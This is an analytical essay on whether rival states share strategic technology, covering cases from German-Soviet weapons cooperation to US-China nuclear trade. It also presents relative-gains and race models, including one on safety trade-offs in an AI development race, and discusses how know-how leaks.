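Accounts differ on how the deal came about. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981) traces it to an offer that the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping made to visiting American senators in April 1979. NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022), based on later interviews, says Deng had already settled it with the CIA director during a night visit to the agency's headquarters that January. In this account, Deng only confirmed the arrangement in April, when Joe Biden, one of the senators, asked whether he would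 go ahead.

American transport planes then brought computers, transmitters and radar to Beijing, where about two dozen National Security Agency technicians trained Chinese operators. The equipment went to two stations in Xinjiang, which ThePrint places at Qitai and Korla. Chinese staff ran the stations, and both governments received the data, which covered the accuracy of new Soviet missiles and the number of warheads they carried. The partnership lasted about a decade, and the CIA has still not released the details.

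As at Lipetsk, one partner provided the land and the other the know-how. The Chinese received advanced equipment and learned to use it, but the two countries did not design anything together. The arrangement was therefore closer to a sale than to joint development, although the governments shared the resulting intelligence. The Americans apparently judged that the data outweighed the risk of China learning from the equipment.

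The United States agreed to upgrade a Chinese fighter aircraft, the F-8, for the same reason. The F-8 was a 1960s interceptor that could fight only in daylight and had little chance against modern Soviet aircraft. China signed an agreement to buy an American electronics system for it in October 1986, according to the CIA's *China's New Westernized F-8 Fighter*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets* reported that the package included 55 sets of equipment, with training and support, for about $550 million, or roughly $10 million per aircraft. The American company Grumman adapted the equipment to the Chinese airframe, and Chinese officers worked on the programme in the United States.

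The F-8 programme would have given China a better interceptor, but not the ability to design or manufacture its radar. It was therefore a sale that involved a good deal of joint engineering. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, though development work on the F-8 continued. China withdrew in May 1990. The National Interest's *Why America Upgraded Chinese Fighter Jets With F-16 Parts* reports that costs had risen so much that China could have built three or four J-7s, a simpler fighter, for the price of one upgrade.

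Neither deal is a clear example of sharing between rivals, because the two governments had established diplomatic relations in January 1979 and American planners mostly saw China as a counterweight to Moscow. They still had one serious quarrel, over American weapons sales to Taiwan, whose pilots might one day have had to fight the upgraded F-8s. Washington was willing to strengthen a state it did not fully trust as long as the Soviet Union seemed the more likely target.

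### Russian engines for American satellites

In the mid-1990s the American company Lockheed Martin needed a more powerful engine for its Atlas rocket and chose the RD-180 from Energomash, a Moscow firm that had built engines for Soviet missiles and space rockets. Energomash adapted the RD-180 from a larger Soviet engine by cutting the number of combustion chambers from four to two. The engine is very efficient because it sends hot, oxygen-rich gas through its turbine, but that gas would burn through ordinary metal. Soviet metallurgists had solved this problem, and American firms had not put a comparable engine into service.

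The RD-180, a Russian rocket engine, first flew in 2000 and from 2002 powered the Atlas V, one of the main rockets for American military and spy satellites. The Pentagon worried about depending on a foreign supplier and at first wanted an American company to be able to build the engine in the United States. The American partner, Pratt & Whitney, obtained the right to do so, but domestic production would have been slow and expensive, and it never began. The United States kept buying finished engines from Russia through a joint sales company. Congress moved to phase them out after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the Atlas V continued to launch national-security satellites until July 2024.

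This case comes close to refuting the claim only if one judges the United States and Russia by their later rivalry. When Lockheed Martin chose the engine, the US government was paying Russia to join the space station and wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home. Energomash developed the engine for an American rocket but kept its manufacturing expertise, so the deal was a sale between states that no longer treated each other as enemies.

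### Coal and steel

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and Germany, which had fought three wars in seventy years, put their coal and steel under a common authority. Coal and steel were the raw materials of artillery, tanks and railways, and Schuman wanted to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. The Community began work in 1952 and lasted until the fifty-year treaty expired in 2002.

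Unlike fusion, coal and steel were already central to economic and military power, which is why European states pooled them. If the French government could see what German steel mills were doing and had a say in their rules, it would notice preparations for war. The European Coal and Steel Community's executive, the High Authority, could tax production, ban subsidies, block mergers and, in a crisis, set quotas and prices.

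However, the members pooled control of a market much more than they pooled technology. Krupp and its French competitors remained separate companies with their own production methods. Under the treaty, the High Authority funded research from its levy on producers, and the results went to firms in all the member countries, but this was a modest part of its work.

The partners were also very unequal. West Germany was still under American, British and French occupation, had no army, and could legally make only 11.1 million tonnes of steel a year. An international authority already supervised the coal and steel of the Ruhr, its industrial heartland. France knew that these controls would not last, because the United States wanted German industry to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. The Community let France exchange a control it was about to lose for one that Germany would accept,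 and it let Germany deal with its neighbours as an equal again. Because American troops were stationed in Germany, France did not have to rely on German goodwill alone.

Colaresi and his co-authors count France and Germany as still rivals when they signed. That makes the Community the most important economic exception, but it depended on an outside guarantor with an army in Europe. In 1952 the same six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, with a common army and joint control over arms production. The French parliament rejected it in August 1954, even though the Americans supported this project too.

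### Reactors and clean energy with China

The AP1000 is a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, with safety systems that keep cooling the core for days without pumps or operators. China agreed to buy four in the mid-2000s on condition that Westinghouse also hand over the technology. This let Chinese companies build later units themselves and develop a larger version. The United States government endorsed the sale in 2006, the year it signed the ITER treaty with China and the Pentagon named China its greatest potential competitor.

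According to Yanliang Pan in *The Foreign Service Journal*, Westinghouse had been unable to find a buyer for its reactor design outside China. American utilities had built almost no new reactors since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Chinese orders gave the company its first chance to build the design, and the builders of two later units in Georgia learned from the Chinese experience. Washington also used access to American reactors as leverage, refusing to allow the trade until China tightened controls on exports of nuclear equipment to countries such as Pakistan.

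Pan argues for reviving this cooperation, which shapes how he presents its benefits to both sides. But he also describes long-standing American concerns that China might use reactor technology in submarines. Officials therefore knowingly accepted a limited military risk in sharing the AP1000, in exchange for exports and Chinese cooperation on proliferation. In 2018 the United States restricted most of this trade.

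The AP1000 deal was a sale with a very generous licence. A 2015 agreement between TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, and the China National Nuclear Corporation came closer to joint development. TerraPower was to build its first advanced reactor in China, but the restrictions of 2018 ended the plan before construction began.

Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US–China Clean Energy Research Center in Beijing in November 2009, with at least $150 million over five years, half from each country. Each government paid only its own researchers, who worked on cleaner coal, efficient vehicles and energy-saving buildings. American officials, worried about losing inventions, made the partners agree on a plan for intellectual property before the research began. Participants owned what they invented alone and had to negotiate terms for sharing the rights to joint inventions.

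As a result, the two sides did much of the work in parallel, each running its half of a project at home and then comparing results. The centre produced research papers, software and some building products, but no joint invention that changed an industry. It ran for a second phase and wound down around 2020. Its rules on inventions protected the participants well but gave companies no reason to bring their best technology to a project with potential competitors.

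American and Chinese scientists also write papers together without any such programme, and the trend in these papers varies by field. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that joint papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Over a ten-year period, joint papers on advanced uses of neural networks and on advanced wireless communication each fell by 54 percent, while those on genetic epidemiology rose by 78 percent and those on seismic imaging by 42 percent. The institute attributes the difference to security concerns.

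That fits the weak version of the claim, since cooperation shrank most in some of the fields with the clearest military and industrial uses. But joint papers on water treatment and urban transport, which are not obvious security matters, also fell by about 46 percent. Some of the change may reflect shifting scientific interests or China's growing ability to do the work alone.

### Nuclear help for an enemy's enemy

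The best quantitative evidence on why states share dangerous technology comes from studies of nuclear exports. Political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann each compiled records of nuclear transfers from the second half of the twentieth century and compared pairs of states that shared with pairs that could have but didn't.

Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) covers only the most sensitive nuclear help: helping to design or build a bomb, supplying weapons-grade material, or helping to build plants that can produce it. Little more than a dozen such cases occurred between 1951 and 2000, including Soviet help to China, French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan. Kroenig used regression analysis to estimate how the likelihood of a transfer varied with the characteristics of the supplier and recipient in each year.

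He found that suppliers were less likely to help a state against which they could project military power. He argues that a supplier would be less free to threaten or attack such a state once it had the bomb, whereas a supplier that could not fight there anyway had less to lose. Suppliers were more likely to help a state that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help if they depended on a superpower for protection. Economic motives, such as supporting a struggling export industry, did not explain the transfers.

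*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, such as research reactors and training. It found that suppliers favoured their military allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. Having a common enemy is therefore linked to both civilian and weapons-related transfers, although the two studies disagree about how worrying civilian help is.

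These results support the explanation given above for the stations in Xinjiang, but they do not show that common enemies make rivals share. Most of the pairs in Kroenig's data were not rivals. France and Israel were both hostile to Nasser's Egypt, and China and Pakistan were both hostile to India, but neither pair threatened each other. The Soviet Union and China were allies when Moscow began helping China build a bomb in the 1950s, and Moscow ended the help as they became rivals. If anything, Kroenig's finding about military power suggests that a state should be especially reluctant to give a bomb to a rival it might have to fight.

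With so few transfers, a handful of cases can change the estimates a great deal, and secret transfers are missing from the data. Both studies measure who shares with whom and treat the supplier as giving technology away. They offer little evidence about partners who develop a weapon together, as the Germans and Soviets did.

### Which version of the claim survives

The table codes the exceptions on the same terms as the famous joint projects.

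| Case | Rivals at signing | Value as governments saw it | Level reached | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–Soviet bases, 1925–33 | Yes, but the threat was remote | Very high; banned weapons | Joint development of gas warfare and some tank technology; training and access at Lipetsk | Shared isolation and a common enemy, Poland |
| German–Soviet pact, 1939–41 | Strong | Very high | Mostly sale and barter | A common target, Poland, and German need for raw materials |
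| Xinjiang stations, from 1979 | Largely lapsed | High | Supply of equipment, with shared data | A common enemy, the Soviet Union |
| F-8 upgrade, 1986–90 | Largely lapsed; dispute over Taiwan | High for China | Sale, with joint engineering | A common enemy, the Soviet Union |
| RD-180 engine, from the mid-1990s | Largely absent | High | Sale | Commercial motive, and fear that Russian missile know-how would spread |
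| Coal and Steel Community, 1951–2002 | Present, though West Germany was occupied and disarmed | Very high; the basis of war | Joint control of the market; separate firms and technology | An outside guarantor, the United States |
| AP1000 reactor, from 2006 | Present but muted | Commercial, with some military risk | Sale and licence | Commercial motive, and Chinese concessions on nuclear exports |
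| Clean Energy Research Center, 2009 to about 2020 | Present but muted | Moderate | Parallel work, with some joint development | Climate diplomacy and low military sensitivity |

Germany and the Soviet Union jointly developed chemical weapons and pooled some of their tank technology, so it is not true that rivals never share weapons technology or key industries. Both governments expected to fight each other eventually, which makes it hard to argue that they were not yet rivals. The European Coal and Steel Community is a second exception if shared control of an industry counts as pooling, though it falls just short if the rivals must share technology.

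The cases fit the weak version better. The most valuable technologies in the table were usually sold, which let the supplier keep the ability to make them, and the deepest partnerships formed when the rivalry was distant, had lapsed or was supervised by a stronger power. The comparison between German-Soviet relations in the 1920s and in 1939 is the most instructive, because the states and the kinds of weapons were largely the same in both periods. Commercial motives were enough for the AP1000 and important for the RD-180, but they led to sales rather than joint development.

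This is still a weak test, since the table has only eight cases, chosen because they looked like exceptions. No one seems to have built a dataset that also records refused offers, such as the Soviet approaches to Berlin in the 1930s, and the many occasions when nobody asked.

Missing cases probably also make the claim look stronger than it is. States have the most reason to hide cooperation with a rival on weapons. The German–Soviet partnership became public in 1926 only because someone leaked it to the press, and the Xinjiang stations stayed secret for more than a year after they opened. There may have been other partnerships that no scandal or open archive ever revealed, and these would count against the claim.

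## How a state weighs shared gains, lost advantage and shared risk

The cases suggest that rivals tend to be reluctant to pool a technology that could transform an economy or an army, even though it would be worth more to each of them than a docking port. Political scientists usually explain this reluctance by relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with what its partner gains from the same deal. A government may turn down a profitable project because its rival would profit more.

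### Grieco's formula

The American political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars who accepted that no authority stands above states to make them keep their promises, but who thought international institutions could still help them cooperate. Grieco replied that even an honest deal can be dangerous, because a partner that gains more from it may later use the difference against you. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes his conclusion that a state expecting this "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment". Grieco put the idea into a formula:

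U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. U is the value the state puts on the outcome after accounting for the gap between the two payoffs, and k is its sensitivity to that gap. A state with k = 0 considers only its own payoff. If k = 1, each point of the partner's lead cancels one point of the state's payoff.

Suppose two states are working on the same technology. Racing would bring the leader 12 and the follower 4, while pooling would bring each of them 14. (These numbers, like all the others in this section's examples, are illustrative and measure nothing real.) The leader values the two outcomes as follows:

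Racing: 12 − k(4 − 12) = 12 + 8k

Pooling: 14 − k(14 − 14) = 14

The leader pools only if 14 is more than 12 + 8k, so k must be below 0.25. It would gain two points by pooling but lose an eight-point lead, so a fairly mild concern for its position is enough to make it refuse. The follower prefers pooling whatever its k, because racing is worth only 4 − 8k to it, so the decision rests with the leader.

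The leader is refusing only an equal split, however. Pooling raises the two states' total from 16 to 28. If the leader took 18 and the follower 10, the leader would keep its eight-point lead and both would be six points better off than if they raced. Such a deal is easy to arrange with money but much harder with know-how, because an engineer who has learned how a machine works can't be limited to a set share of that knowledge. ITER's members handled the problem partly by leaving the most commercially valuable component, the breeding blanket, largely out of the shared project.

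States also compete over how to divide shared gains. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that whenever two states divide something worth fighting over, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. He counts the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line on their disputed border as a relative loss for India, even if goodwill followed. His argument is right about land and shares of a fixed total. A joint project can increase the total, but the partners still have to divide it.

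Lieshout found another fault in Grieco's account, which compared a state's payoff with its partner's but neglected what would happen to the state without a deal. In Lieshout's example, a state dislikes how much an ally would gain from an alliance but joins because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The earlier example avoids this fault by comparing pooling with racing. Considering the alternative to a deal also helps explain the German–Soviet bases, since without sharing, Germany in the 1920s would have had to do without the banned weapons or risk being caught testing them at home.

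### Why strategic value raises k

Lieshout reports that Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. It should be higher when the partner is a possible enemy and when the partner can quickly turn its gains into military power. A state that falls behind in film production loses some income, but a state that falls behind in missile guidance may have to give way in the next crisis. *Trade in War*, a book on commerce between states that are fighting each other, applies the same reasoning to individual products. It focuses on how long the enemy would need to turn the gains from a trade into strength on the battlefield. If that would take a long time, a government has reason to keep trading even during the war. If it would be quick, the government should stop, unless stopping would lose it so much revenue that its own long-term security would suffer.

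Strategic value has opposite effects on pooling. It raises V, because the technology is more worth having, and it raises k, because the partner's possession of it is more worrying. For the weak version of the claim to hold, k has to rise fast enough to outweigh the larger payoff. In the example, if the technology became twice as valuable and every payoff doubled, the limit on k would still be 0.25. But the leader's actual k would probably rise, so a government that was willing to pool before might now refuse.

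Grieco's own evidence came from trade. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work, he examined six international codes on non-tariff trade barriers in the 1980s. The European Community cooperated well on customs valuation but resisted the codes on technical standards and government purchasing. It stood to gain from those codes but expected the United States to gain more. Because the Community and the United States were allies, the finding also suggests why Europe and Japan build separate fusion blankets, but it is weaker evidence about rivals. European industries may also have lobbied against codes that hurt them without any concern for the balance of power.

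A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe k directly. An analyst might infer a high k from a government's refusal to cooperate, then use that k to explain the refusal. This is circular, like calling fusion a low-value technology because rivals share it. The formula can be tested only if something else predicts k in advance, such as the time needed to convert a technology into weapons or the likelihood of war.

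### Three replies to Grieco

When there are only two states, any lead one gives up goes to its only rival. Another political scientist, Duncan Snidal, argued that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most in this case and matters less as the number of states grows. Suppose the leader in the example has several rivals, compares itself with their average, and pools with one of them while the others stay at 4. With two rivals, the limit on k rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. With five rivals, pooling raises their average only from 4 to 6 while the leader rises from 12 to 14, so the leader keeps its eight-point lead and should pool however high its k.

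This effect depends on some rivals staying outside the project. If all of them joined, the leader would lose its lead over everyone and the limit would fall back to 0.25. ITER includes most large technological powers, so Snidal's argument does little to explain that project. His argument fits the German–Soviet partnership better, because Poland, the enemy both partners cared about most, got nothing. An average may also be the wrong measure for a government that fears one rival far more than the rest. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes Snidal's conclusion for other reasons, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

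Robert Powell objected to treating k as a fixed preference. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) uses a simple game-theoretic model to link a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces. The constraint that matters most here is how much a state would lose by using force. If it would lose little enough to make war a realistic option, a partner that gains more today could use that advantage to attack later. If it would lose more in a war than it could win, the same gap is much less threatening. Miller summarizes Powell's later work as arguing that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because the security environment, including whether attackers have an advantage over defenders, determines how much states care about relative gains.

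Powell's argument explains k by something that can be observed separately, and it fits the change in German–Soviet relations. In the 1920s Germany's army was too small to attack the Soviet Union, and the two armies worked closely together. By 1939 an attack was a real possibility, and the two countries mostly traded. The Cold War fits less well. Nuclear weapons made war between the superpowers enormously destructive, which should have lowered k, yet the United States still objected to selling computers to the Serpukhov institute. Perhaps governments also fear losing bargaining power in crises that stop short of war, or fear technologies that might weaken nuclear deterrence.

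*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) argued that fear of relative gains would not prevent economic cooperation after the Cold War. In a world of several major powers, a state can seldom make itself safer by trading less with one of them. Trade between the states that threaten each other most is also unlikely to benefit one side much more than the other. And breaking off trade can make a rival more hostile, which makes the state less safe.

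States have traded with likely enemies. The United States sold oil to Japan until 1941, and *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases even war had no significant effect on trade between them. But trading with a rival is different from pooling technology with it, so Liberman's argument is stronger against the idea that rivals avoid all economic dealings than against the claim that they seldom pool strategic technology. His optimism about trade also fits the years just after he wrote better than it fits 2018, when the United States restricted nuclear exports to China.

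### What the formula explains about fusion and particle physics

Particle physics is the simpler case. CERN publishes its results for members and outsiders alike, so W and V are roughly equal and k multiplies a gap close to zero. Some gap remains because a country with better laboratories and industry can do more with the same publication, but it would have had that advantage without CERN.

Fusion is more complicated, because ITER's members do expect a valuable industry eventually. The long wait makes sharing more attractive because a partner in ITER saves construction money now, whereas a lead in commercial fusion would pay off decades later. If all the payoffs were equally far off, discounting them for the delay would not change the comparison between racing and pooling.

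Suppose the leader's two-point gain from pooling is money saved today, while its eight-point lead would come in 28 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the lead is worth only about two points now, so the limit on k rises from 0.25 to about 1 and many more governments would accept the deal. Delay may also lower k, since a state that sees its partner pulling ahead has time to catch up before the gap becomes dangerous.

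The same reasoning explains why the three governments kept fusion secret in the early 1950s, when they thought a reactor might be close, but discussed it openly in 1958. It also predicts that ITER's members will share less as a commercial reactor gets closer, especially about the parts that determine whose companies sell it.

### Adding a shared catastrophe

In the analysis so far, the worst outcome for a state is losing the race. Some technologies could also cause a catastrophe that hurts both rivals, whoever builds them first. Let winning be worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −C to each side. If C = 0, a catastrophe is as bad as losing, and if C = 1, it is as far below losing as losing is below winning.

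Let q be the state's chance of winning the race and s its share of a joint project. The chance of catastrophe is r if the two sides race and j if they pool. For the moment, the state cares only about its own payoff. Its expected payoffs are:

Racing: (1 − r)q − rC

Pooling: (1 − j)s − jC

Pooling is better when its payoff is larger. Multiplying out both sides gives:

s − j(s + C) > q − r(q + C)

Moving r to one side and dividing by q + C gives the threshold:

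r > [q − s + j(s + C)] / (q + C)

Suppose a leader has a 70 percent chance of winning the race (q = 0.7) and would get half the gains from a joint project (s = 0.5) that carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe (j = 0.05). If C = 0, the leader should pool only if racing carries more than a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. The threshold falls to 16 percent if C = 1 and 7 percent if C = 9.

The reason is easier to see if the same threshold is written in another way:

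r > j + (1 − j)(q − s) / (q + C)

The second term expresses the leader's lost advantage as extra risk. As C grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches j. A government that regards the catastrophe as very bad therefore mainly needs to judge whether racing is riskier than the joint project. Who is ahead, the deciding factor in Grieco's example, becomes almost irrelevant.

Fear of a technology, even with a high C, favours pooling only when governments believe that working together reduces the danger. If the joint project's risk were 15 percent, the threshold for C = 9 would be about 17 percent, so a government that put the danger of racing at 10 percent should race. A joint project could be safer than racing because nobody is forcing the pace. It could also be as dangerous, if its members had to hurry to stay ahead of states outside it, or if they agreed on goals but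 not on precautions.

They would also have to agree roughly on r, which is the hardest number to estimate because it describes an event that has not happened. Leaders and followers have different reasons to doubt estimates of it. A follower with a 30 percent chance of winning would rather have half of a joint project even if racing were somewhat safer, so a leader may suspect that the follower's warnings are a way to catch up.

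The leader can also be compensated in this model. If its share equals its chance of winning, so that s = q = 0.7, the second term is zero and the leader should pool whenever racing is riskier than the joint project, even if C = 0. The follower would get 0.3, its own chance of winning. As with the 18–10 split, this assumes that the partners can divide control over a technology as precisely as money.

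### A partner that defects

Concern for relative gains still matters when a catastrophe is possible. If k = 1, the leader values winning at 2, because it gains 1 and is also 1 ahead, and it values losing at −1. An equal share of the joint project is still worth 0.5. A catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it puts neither ahead. The leader's thresholds roughly double for C = 1 and rise from 7 to 11 percent for C = 9.

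The partner might also defect, for example by using what it learned from the joint project to restart its own programme in secret. Suppose the chance of this is 20 percent. The two sides would then be racing again, with the same danger as before, but the former leader would have lost its lead and its chance of winning would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.3. The next section explains how a partner could gain so much from joint work. The table shows how risky racing must be before the leader should pool.

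| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader cares only about its own payoff | Leader also weighs the gap (k = 1) | Partner has a 20% chance of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 57% | 41% |
| 1 | 16% | 32% | 21% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% |

As C grows, all three columns approach 5 percent, the risk of the joint project. The chance of defection raises the threshold by about nine percentage points when C = 0, five when C = 1 and one when C = 9, so distrust matters less the worse the catastrophe would be. A government that is moderately afraid of catastrophe might therefore reasonably refuse even a partner that will probably keep its word.

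Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating, because a partner that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. But in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon points out that agreements are also harder to reach when states expect to deal with each other for a long time. Each side will have to live with the terms for longer, so it has more reason to hold out for better ones. For a joint project, this means a longer dispute over s, during which both sides may keep racing.

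Miller also notes that the standard argument that repeated dealings favour cooperation assumes both players will be there for the next round, which may not be true if one side can eliminate the other. The more decisive the advantage a technology gives its first owner, the less a state has to fear from punishment if it breaks an agreement to get there first. Lieshout, however, argues that states value their reputation for keeping promises more when they have few possible partners. That might restrain a great power whose only capable partner is its rival, but it would do little if breaking a promise won that power a permanent advantage.

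### Mutual restraint

Rivals can also reduce the danger without building anything together, through mutual restraint, in which each limits its own development and keeps its own know-how. If the leader's chance of eventually winning, q, stays at 0.7 and the chance of catastrophe under restraint is m, its expected payoff is (1 − m)q − mC. This is the racing formula with m in place of r, so restraint is better than racing whenever m is below r.

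The threshold for choosing between restraint and pooling is the same as before, with m in place of r. For C = 9, a leader that cares only about its own payoff should prefer restraint to pooling unless restraint carries more than a 7 percent risk. If restraint is as safe as pooling, the leader should always prefer restraint, because restraint lets it keep its lead. That may be one reason rivals have signed arms control treaties on weapons they would never have built together.

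Restraint has drawbacks that this calculation omits. Both sides wait longer for the technology's benefits, and each must be able to check that the other has slowed down. A follower that expects to overtake the leader may also reject an agreement that freezes their positions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", beyond which one of them would do better to attack. Arming to deter an attack makes peace more expensive and so less attractive, which tightens the constraint. In this model, two states that want restraint may still be unable to go as far as they would like.

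### Races in which the danger depends on the racers

The threshold treats r as given, but the danger of a race depends on how much safety the racers give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. If it does, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

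When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. If the leader chooses a safety level of S, the follower must cut its own safety to just below S minus the lead in skill to overtake it. The follower prefers this to losing whenever S is greater than the lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. The leader therefore sets its safety at lead ÷ e, or at the maximum of 1 if the lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The exact figures mean little, but the drop shows how much of the danger comes from hostility and not only from the technology.

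This result complicates Grieco's argument. Enmity resembles k, since both measure how much a state minds its rival coming out ahead. In Grieco's formula, a hostile leader is less willing to pool, but in the race model hostility also makes racing more dangerous, which is a reason to pool. Close races are more dangerous too, and a leader that is only slightly ahead gives up little by accepting an equal share. In theory, then, pooling makes most sense for two hostile states that are almost level, but these are also the states least likely to trust each other to keep a bargain.

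*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies the problem of risky races to states and distinguishes between a leader and a laggard. The simple model above suggests why their positions matter. A state that takes a little more risk improves its chance of winning but endangers what it already expects to get. With C = 0, a laggard with a 30 percent chance of winning has less than half as much to lose from a disaster as a leader with a 70 percent chance, so it should accept much more risk for the same improvement. With C = 9, both have so much to lose that the difference nearly vanishes. A laggard that gives the catastrophe little weight is therefore more dangerous than one that fears it as much as the leader does.

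Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, and even about their own. A team has less reason to think that a small cut in safety will win the race if it doesn't know how far ahead its rival is. This complicates both pooling and mutual restraint, because governments would need to learn much about each other's programmes before agreeing to either. If the talks failed, they might go back to racing with a clearer idea of how close the race was. The model leaves out negotiation, so it can't show whether the chance of an agreement would be worth that risk.

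## How joint work leaks military and industrial know-how

In the last example, a defecting partner could do so much damage because the joint project had taught it enough to overtake the leader. The numbers were invented, but real partners do learn things from each other that their governments never agreed to share. This leakage often happens without spies or bad faith, because engineers who want a shared machine to work have good reason to ask and answer each other's questions.

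### How know-how reaches a partner

Documents are the easiest channel to control. Partners who join two machines exchange drawings, tolerances and tables of loads, and a well-defined interface keeps these to a minimum. For example, launching a satellite on a foreign rocket can require very little exchange. The rocket and satellite shake together during launch, so someone has to calculate the forces on both at once. The satellite maker condenses its detailed structural model into a much smaller one that shakes in nearly the same way, and the launch company attaches this to its own model of the rocket. Many different satellites could produce the same small model, so the launch company can't work backwards to the real design. The Chinese government made this point in a July 1999 rebuttal of American accusations, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999). China had an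 obvious interest in the conclusion, but the method is standard in commercial launches. Documents about harmless-looking equipment can still be sensitive, since even a device that only makes a warhead safer may reveal something about the warhead.

Components are harder to protect because the partner has to receive them. A contract can forbid the partner from opening a part, and a seal can show whether it has been opened, but the partner can still measure the part, X-ray it, cut it up and analyse the metal. These methods reveal more about the part's design than about how to make it. Pratt & Whitney had access to finished RD-180 rocket engines and the right to build more, but production in the United States would have been slow and expensive.

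Test data shows how close a part comes to its limits. If the connections between parts are well defined, each partner can test its own part at home and report only how it behaves where it meets the others. When the partners test the assembled machine, they all see the readings. Abdou expected members of the ITER fusion project to withhold their blanket test results from any country that had none to trade, which suggests that such data is valuable.

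A clean interface between two partners' systems protects their know-how least when something breaks. The fault could be on either side, so the partners have to look beyond the interface to find it. Soviet engineers had to explain the Soyuz 11 valve failure to NASA even though the valve had nothing to do with the docking port. A failure review also shows the less experienced side what good investigators suspect first and which tests they order.

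People also take skills home. The German and Soviet officers who trained together at the Kama tank school took what they had learned back to their own armies. This can happen in projects among allies too. In the early 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He had access to Urenco's centrifuge designs. He went home in 1975 and led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb.

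Separating the partners' teams with a clean interface slows the spread of skills but can't stop it wherever people train or solve problems together. American export law therefore treats expertise as something a company can export. The State Department holds that anyone may give a foreigner an encyclopedia article, but a rocket engineer who provides the same article during a technical discussion may need a licence, because an expert can guide the discussion by choosing what to provide.

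### When civilian and military uses look alike

How much a leak matters depends on what the partner can do with the know-how. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control, classifies technologies by two properties that help assess this. It starts from a trade-off in treaties that limit weapons. Inspections must give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but must not expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

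One property of a technology is its distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but a laboratory that grows dangerous microbes for medical research may look much like one that grows them for weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

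The other property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It determines how much inspectors would see beyond what they came to check. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it isn't building armed drones could also learn about its power systems and how many military drones the country could make in a war. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of the country's forces.

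If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but it has few uses overall, states can accept close inspection, because inspectors will see little else. If it is widely used but its military uses are easy to identify, each side can check from a distance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to identify, states would have to inspect closely to learn enough, and that would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

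### The evidence from arms control

To test the theory, they classified 24 weapon technologies, which made 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. For each episode, they checked whether states had reached agreements and how the states verified them. They rated 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

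Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence because they changed in opposite directions. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better spy satellites might also explain the change, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the two kinds of rocket.

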